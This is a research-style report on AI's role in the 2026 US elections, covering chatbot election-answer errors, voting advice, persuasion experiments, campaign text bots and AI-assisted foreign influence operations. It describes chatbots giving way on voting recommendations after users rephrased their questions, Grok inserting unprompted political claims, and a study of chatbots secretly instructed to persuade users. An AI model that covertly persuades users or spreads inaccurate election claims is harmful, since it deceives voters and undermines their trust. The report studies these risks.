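Even a low error rate can affect many people if enough of them ask. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in mid-October were using chatbots to get information about the election. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard, while only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail.

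The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so about 21.6 million were using chatbots for election information, and about 8.6 million of those asked about the mechanics of voting. If each asked one question and 5 to 8% of the answers were wrong, as in Greene's audit, the chatbots would have given between 430,000 and 690,000 wrong answers. At the 12% rate from the ten-state audit, the total would be just over a million.

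Far fewer people would lose a vote, because some of the errors are harmless, some users check the answer, and others weren't going to vote anyway. If one wrong answer in 50 led to a lost vote, Greene's rates would imply about 9,000 to 14,000 lost votes across the country. The one in 50 is a guess, and sampling error alone could put Pew's 40% anywhere from about 34% to 46%. Still, the total would be many times the 500 votes in the robocall example. The losses would also be scattered across states and parties, while Kramer's calls targeted one party in one state. However, errors that are more common in Spanish would affect Spanish-speaking communities more.

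The estimate covers only people who knew they were using a chatbot. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. Polls about future use gave higher figures than Pew's. In May, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reported that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Some of those voters probably never did, or hadn't yet when Pew asked.

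### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Errors are harder to spot when a chatbot recommends a candidate than when it gives a polling date, because anyone can look up the date, while the right candidate depends on what the voter wants. In Pew's survey, 40% of those using chatbots for the election, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to choose. Jonathan Nagler of New York University, whose work Bode and Groome also describe, found in two collections of chatbot conversations that people asked for political facts much more often than for judgements.

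Companies train the main chatbots not to express political opinions, but users can often get around this by rephrasing the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a story from the New York Times, describes how Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and help voting strategically, it gave her voter guides. She also wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. In Georgia, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which Republican candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and then suggested Brad Raffensperger. Johnson said he wasn't sure everything was correct.

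These voters saved a lot of time. Rikki Powers of Baltimore said he spent one hour researching with Claude, compared with about 20 hours of research the last time he voted. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise do, and few would spend hours studying local races. That is a fair defence of using a chatbot to gather information, particularly if the voter opens some of the links, as Powers did, but a weaker defence of letting the chatbot decide how to vote.

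In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority tested how well chatbots match voters to parties. It gave four chatbots the views of invented voters, each of whose positions matched a particular party's, and asked which party each voter should support. The authority could compare the chatbots with existing Dutch online voting aids, which put the same statements to everyone and compare the answers with the parties' positions.

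In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot chose one of these two more than 80% of the time. The chatbots tended to send right-leaning voters to the Party for Freedom and left-leaning voters to GroenLinks-PvdA, and they often missed smaller or more central parties even when those parties matched the voter's views. The two favoured parties went on to win 46 of the 150 seats. The authority told people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

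A tilt like this can arise without a company building in a political preference. The two parties were prominent in the campaign, so a model that learns from news coverage may name them too often. The effect on a voter who follows the advice is the same either way. Newer models may do better, but users can't easily tell, because chatbots, unlike voting aids, don't apply a published scoring method.

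Chatbots may also give different voters different answers. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, a team of researchers including Adam Berinsky of MIT said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, though Berinsky warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. David Rand of Cornell University told the New York Times, in the story The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that AI tends to mirror a user's biases. Before a school board election, he had given the program a good source to work from, an hour-long video of a candidate forum, and asked it who best matched his values.

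A chatbot's voting advice can be politically balanced and still rest on basic mistakes. *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes a BBC test before the 2026 Welsh parliament election. Microsoft's Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency, and Gemini's list of people who might usually stand in one seat included a member who had died the year before.

### Campaigning for the chatbots' answers

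Campaigns have noticed that voters are asking language models about candidates and issues. Run for Something, a left-wing group that supports candidates, launched CampSight, a service that tracks what the models produce on these subjects and suggests ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most often. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, as Xinhua reported.

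The usual method is to publish more material online in a form that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. A campaign that puts its tax policy on a clear web page helps voters as well as itself. The method does harm when a campaign publishes false or one-sided claims about an opponent and a chatbot repeats them in neutral-sounding prose. Russian operations have also tried to plant claims in chatbots' sources.

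AI answers about voting rules are fairly well protected from manipulation, because states publish the rules. In the ten-state audit, government pages made up 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voter questions, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone had manipulated the sources. Answers about candidates are more vulnerable. In the States United study, ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor cited Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, between five and six times on average. Almost none of the answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site.

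Velez expects the current tools to favour candidates who appear often in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. If no reporter covered a school board race, one candidate's bullet points could supply most of the information available to a chatbot, whereas a Senate campaign's own pages compete with thousands of news stories.

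## Persuasion of voters by chatbots

A campaign can influence chatbots' answers indirectly by publishing material for them to find, but whoever runs a chatbot can instruct it to argue for a candidate or a policy. Researchers have tested this in large experiments since 2024, and most have found that a few minutes of conversation can change political opinions, sometimes substantially. It is much less clear how often voters would have such a conversation if nobody paid them to.

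### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate a candidate or policy, usually from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while the control group typically chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the candidate or policy again, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings.

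The control group is necessary because answers can change for reasons other than persuasion, such as a second look at the question. Suppose both groups start with an average of 40, and the persuaded group ends at 50 and the control group at 42. The effect is eight points rather than ten, because the control group rose by two points without being persuaded. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, which they wouldn't be if people chose for themselves whether to discuss politics with a chatbot.

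On a scale where 0 is complete support for one candidate and 100 is complete support for the other, someone who moves from 10 to 18 will still vote the same way. An eight-point effect therefore doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their vote.

### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes how more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.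 The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump.

The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. There, the chatbots moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had double-digit effects. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years by 2024, so their minds were probably harder to change about him than about a drug law.

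Few of the American participants changed how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbot made people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). About a third of the effect remained a month later.

Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, and the use of factual claims was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often. The researchers checked the claims with an AI model, which they validated against professional fact-checkers and politically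 balanced groups of ordinary people. Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, noted that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that chatbots may reproduce imbalances in what the models have learned.

All the participants knew that they were talking to an AI and, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, that it would try to persuade them. This may have put some of them on their guard. It also means the experiment didn't test persuasion by a chatbot that hides its purpose.

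### Facts, training and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid.

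Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, that people shift their views after reading an AI-written message, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban. Conversation is more persuasive. In the British experiments, a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

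Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times the computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. The later training that companies use to shape a model's answers could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models specifically to persuade. They used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average for two open models, which anyone can download. The smaller one's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the older version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only about 0.6 points. Training the open models to copy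 the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

The instructions also mattered. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that human persuaders use did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which restates an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

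The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 points. But the claims tended to be less accurate when a chatbot relied on them more. An AI checker rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions emphasised facts.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition of the experiment (16% of 5.6 claims).

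The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both December 2025 studies, told Science News that a chatbot with a quota of facts will eventually run out of good ones. If he is right, a chatbot could be just as persuasive using only accurate claims on subjects where it had enough of them.

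### Tailoring a message to one voter

Much of the earlier concern about AI persuasion was about microtargeting, or tailoring a message to an individual or group. A campaign can't pay staff to write a different argument for every voter, but a language model can do it cheaply. As Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tailoring works only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers disagree about how much they do. If an argument about hospital waiting times persuades nearly everyone equally, a campaign gains nothing by sending it only to nurses.

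In the British experiments, personalisation made the chatbots slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, so personalisation increased it by less than 5%.

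A US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction. The larger British experiments did detect one, so the US study might also have missed a small benefit from customisation.

Personal data may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness because voters already tell it what matters to them during the conversation. A voter's message that they can't afford their rent, for example, is more useful for persuading them than their age and party. Personal data could still be valuable for deciding whom to contact.

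### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, reports experiments comparing how well chatbots and people persuade. British participants discussed a policy by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

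| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used more facts, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

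The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points either way), and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could say in the time, and there is little sign that it argued better sentence for sentence.

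The chat software may have exaggerated that advantage. To keep out AI-generated text, it stopped the human persuaders from pasting anything in, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign volunteer could paste in prepared answers and type while waiting.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in January would therefore probably affect a November vote much less than one in the last week of the campaign.

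### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether chatbots can also get people to act. The study involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

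The strategies that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. Combining several techniques was the most effective way to get signatures, at 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that effects on attitudes and on signing the petition were uncorrelated. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and even with 15, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a result near zero. It is more informative that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

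This suggests that chatbots might be useful in elections for getting supporters to act as well as for winning over opponents. But signing a petition is much easier than voting. Participants could sign immediately after the conversation, while a voter may have to remember it for days and then travel to a polling place. In a related experiment on charitable giving by the debater study's team, AI raised more money than professional canvassers on the day, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

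### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These experiments all guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. In everyday use, most people open a chatbot to get help with work or plan a trip, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to have its chatbot bring up politics. Grok brought up politics unprompted in May 2025, when it began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. The more worrying possibility is that a company could do this too subtly for anyone to notice.

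Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested that possibility in a study dated November 25. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those of the commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

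- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular government payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The hidden instructions told the chatbot to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes.

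The researchers measured the results in standard deviations (SD), which show how widely people's answers spread and allow comparison between different scales. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a five-point scale, the shifts were about 0.05 and 0.49 points. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have moved the result by an estimated one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

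### How much of the difference is exposure

Basic income came up at least once for only 60% of the hidden-persuasion group. The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole group, including the 40% who never met the topic. Dividing by the share who did gives the average effect per person exposed:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The division assumes that the hidden instructions affected only the 60% of users whose conversations touched on basic income. That is reasonable, because the chatbot should have behaved normally when the topic didn't come up. But if the instructions also affected its answers about welfare or unemployment in other conversations, the remaining users' views may have shifted slightly too, and 0.057 would be too high.

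Velez and colleagues use a stricter method and get 0.068 SD. They count only conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it was told to argue, and they allow for people in the other groups who heard such arguments anyway. They therefore divide by a difference of 51 percentage points instead of 60. Their figure is about a fifth of the open effect, so the choice of method makes little difference.

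Limited exposure can't be the main explanation. If each exposed person had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the group average would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD, more than six times the observed effect. Most of the shortfall must be because each encounter persuaded people less. In a typical conversation where the hidden chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that mentioned the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey.

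More frequent mentions didn't make the chatbots more persuasive. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views didn't change more.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, the hidden-persuasion group rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

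### How far the result applies to elections

The study covered only basic income, an issue that most Americans rarely think about. Velez and colleagues chose it because they thought opinions on it would be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. That seems right for a presidential race, but effects in a school board race may be closer to those for basic income, since voters have few existing opinions about little-known candidates.

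All the participants lived in the United States, about three-quarters of them in California, and Democrats were overrepresented. Open conversations had much larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the American presidential race, so hidden persuasion might also work better elsewhere.

The researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had come across the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. Ordinary users would probably have come across it less often. However, participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

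The test may also have understated what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade, though such training had made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. A company could also tilt answers on many subjects for years, but that would give outside auditors more chances to catch it by repeating the same questions and checking whether the answers changed.

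Chatbots have the best opportunity to persuade voters when users raise politics themselves. Few conversations are about elections, even though about one in twelve American adults used chatbots for election information in 2026. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

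A small effect could still decide a close race if one company reached enough people. Suppose a third of voters used the same chatbot, and hidden persuasion moved one in a hundred of those users from one candidate to the other. The winner's margin would change by about two-thirds of a percentage point. The experiment can't rule out either an effect of that size or no effect at all.

### Campaign bots that text voters

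Campaigns can start conversations with voters by text, and in 2026 several companies offered bots that hold these conversations on a candidate's behalf. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes bots trained by companies to sound like the candidate and able to talk to thousands of people at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which the campaign can use in later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in late October that campaigns were experimenting with the technology to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

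Convos, one of these companies, trains its models on a candidate's website, past remarks and favoured talking points. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee, hired it for Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos texted more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. One of its founders called the bot "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who receives a text can reply later with a question about the campaign.

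Those figures mean that only about one voter in a hundred had a conversation. If those conversations had worked as well as the ones in Canada and Poland, which shifted opponents' voting intentions by about 10 percentage points, the bot would have won about 1,000 votes. If the same million people had watched a conventional ad with the average effect that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured, 0.7 points, the ad would have won about 7,000. The comparison ignores cost and how quickly each effect fades, but it shows how much a low response rate can limit a very persuasive tool.

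The actual number of votes changed was probably lower still. People who reply to a political text are likely more interested in politics than average, and many will already support the sender. Given the petition results, a bot could be more useful for encouraging those supporters to vote. As far as the published figures show, nobody has tested whether the Wisconsin conversations changed turnout or votes.

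### When persuasion is a harm

Campaigns exist to persuade voters, and a chatbot that wins someone over with accurate arguments in a candidate's name is doing what a good canvasser would do. The conversation can also benefit the voter, who may learn more about the policy discussed.

Persuasion by a chatbot becomes harmful when the chatbot conceals whose side it is on. People reasonably discount what an interested party tells them, but they can't do this if they think they are getting neutral help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides some evidence that people do discount in this way. In the study, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. Voters can still discount the arguments of a text bot that names the committee paying for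 it, but not those of a general-purpose chatbot secretly instructed to persuade them. Foreign governments have a particular reason to hide their role, since voters would discount their arguments heavily.

False claims do harm even when the sponsor is known, and voters seem to be poor at noticing them in conversation. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up. Checking 37 claims after a 14-minute chat would take most people much longer than the chat. Ordinary political advertising is often selective or misleading too, so a fair assessment has to compare the chatbot with what the voter would otherwise have seen. Some models in the debater experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less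 accurate.

Unequal access to persuasive chatbots and to voters could give one side an unfair advantage. A well-funded campaign can buy more conversations, and a company that makes a leading model can decide which positions the model will argue for. But the British researchers made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one of the time, so persuasive ability is becoming easier to obtain. Access to voters is probably much less equal. A local candidate can download a similar model, but few candidates can text a million people, and none runs a chatbot that much of the electorate uses every day.

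## Foreign influence operations that use AI

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. A foreign government that runs one to sway voters abroad has as much trouble finding an audience as a local candidate does. Russia and Iran ran such operations long before generative AI existed, and most of the methods operators used in autumn 2026 were old.

### What AI does at each stage

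An operation usually goes through six stages:

1. The operators choose a target, such as a candidate in a close race, and an audience that might believe the worst of that person.
2. They produce a video, an article or a batch of comments.
3. They set up a false identity to publish it, such as an invented journalist, a copied news logo or an account in a real person's name.
4. They plant it where people could come across it.
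5. They amplify it with other accounts that they control or rent, so that it looks popular.
6. Real people or news outlets pick it up and pass it on.

AI helps foreign influence operations most with producing content. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University, examines DCWeekly, a fake American news site with Russian links. After the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023 to rewrite stories, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

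AI makes false identities more convincing, since a chatbot can write an invented person's biography and keep their English fluent. It does little to reduce the cost of fake accounts, which is already low. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge put the average price of verifying a fake account with an American phone number at about 26 cents.

AI has changed the other stages less. Operators can already learn from newspapers which races are close. Bots (automated accounts) could repost a video long before chatbots existed, and a real person with a large following still has to decide to share it. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, as saying that operators who can't get content in front of people in a credible way are "going to struggle getting it across".

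Some operators don't use AI for most of their material. OpenAI describes a Russian group that promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. The group had ChatGPT write social media comments and told it to remove linguistic clues that the writers were Russian. But many articles on the institute's website were real academic writing, copied and sometimes published under a false name.

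### Matryoshka's fake celebrity clips

Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, is a Russia-linked network that posts short fake news clips under the logos of real outlets. Check First and Reset Tech, two groups that track it, counted 230 separate pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. They attributed much of the rise, from about 19 a month to about 65, to AI tools that anyone can use.

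In September 2026 the Matryoshka network turned to the US midterms. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with the CNN logo in which celebrities seem to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles and urge people not to vote for the party's House and Senate candidates. Lautman's *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the makers altered the audio in real footage of people such as Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd.

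Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, identified the videos as Matryoshka's. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, told Politico about a classified US report on Russia's campaign. They said the report described Moscow using AI to undermine trust in candidates and the elections, but found no proven attempt to hack voting systems or campaign networks. Outsiders can't check a classified report, and the two men belong to the party under attack, though they warned that Russia could also target Republicans who support Ukraine. Russia's embassy in Washington has denied interfering in US elections in the past.

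Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that a clip on X could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. When real people share a video, its views normally keep rising for a while as viewers pass it on, so an abrupt stop suggests that someone ordered a batch of fake views. The operators may have wanted the clips to look popular to other users, or to whoever was paying for them.

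One earlier clip attributed to the network did reach a large real audience. In February 2025, a fake E! News report claimed that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it, and it drew millions of views. The network had posted many other clips that drew little attention, so a share by one famous person increased its reach more than posting extra clips did.

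If the main purpose is to spread distrust, an operation can succeed even when few people believe any one clip. Himes told reporters that the Russians were trying "to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy", according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). News coverage of the fakes can add to the distrust, because people who never saw them hear that the internet is full of Russian forgeries. Journalists and fact-checkers therefore have some reason to ignore a clip that only bots have watched.

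### The false accusation against Talarico

By October, James Talarico had faced months of AI attack ads from American sponsors. On October 20, two weeks before Election Day, an X account in the name of one of his former pupils posted two videos in which a man accused him of a sexual assault in 2012. From 2011 to 2013, Talarico had taught at the school named in the post, so the story fit his public biography.

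*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a strongly partisan newsletter, describes most fully how the operators planted the video. Someone set up the account in September and left it idle for a month, which would have made it look less like an account created for one post. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up.

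Lead Stories telephoned the real former pupil the next day. He said he was not the man in the video, which he called "very bad AI". He also said Talarico had been a great teacher who had never behaved improperly towards him. He thought somebody had taken the pictures from his Facebook page. A detection tool rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated, and the lips didn't fully match the sound. The operators gained credibility by using a real former pupil of Talarico's, but this also allowed a reporter to find and question him.

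A second video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed allegations to Haya Akbik, one of his former interns. Akbik told the Associated Press that the allegations were "completely made up", according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). Hany Farid, who specializes in detecting fakes, judged that the Talarico video was likely AI-generated and called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

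Researchers at Clemson and at two firms that investigate online manipulation, Graphika and Alethea, linked the Talarico videos to Storm-1516, a Russian network. Darren Linvill of Clemson found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. The plot also resembled that of a video the network spread in October 2024, in which a man posing as a former student of Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, accused Walz of abuse.

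US intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia for the Walz story within days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had exposed some Russian videos in past elections, but in 2026 neither it nor the Russian embassy responded to the Associated Press. Talarico's spokesman said powerful people were slandering him with "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories".

X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. One post had passed 1.3 million views, according to NBC News figures cited by Meduza. Suppose one in ten views came from a different Texas voter, and one in ten of those voters believed the accusation. If all 13,000 of those believers had planned to vote for Talarico and then didn't, he would have lost votes equal to about 0.16% of the roughly eight million cast in Texas's 2022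 midterm. Both one-in-ten fractions are invented, and some of the views may have been fake. The video could have affected the result of an extremely close race, and it hurt Talarico and his former pupil even if it changed few votes.

### Seven invented reporters

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* named "Bogus Bylines", reached readers by getting editors to publish its articles. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran and sometimes about American politics. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, write the pitches and draft internal reports. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

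That is around seven articles a month, one for each invented reporter. One or two competent freelancers could have written as much, so AI's main contribution can't have been volume. Linvill thinks the quality of the writing mattered more. He told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce English that legitimate outlets would publish.

OpenAI attributed the accounts to Iran because they seemed to originate there and their users mostly wrote prompts in Persian. It said the activity resembled the work of a company for hire, but it couldn't identify the company or a client, so no particular organization had an accusation to deny. OpenAI's findings are good evidence that the operators were in Iran, but very little evidence that Iran's government hired them.

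NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identifies two of the outlets. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the reporters and later took down their author pages. One of the seven posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts before they appear.

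One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and the operators' own social media comments drew little more. Nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles. Readers can be persuaded without commenting, so low engagement is weaker evidence of failure for an article than for a video on X.

OpenAI rates the impact of operations from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Iranian campaign scored 4 and a Russian operation in Latin America scored 5. The Russian operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one such event took place, and a Polish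 outlet reported it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

The scale, which Nimmo devised, measures how far a story travels between platforms, news media and public figures, not how many people believe it. A story can therefore score high because one politician reacted to it. In the Peruvian case, the deception that mattered was a letter or call to a school, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the operators' work. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they hadn't caused.

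### How investigators attribute an operation

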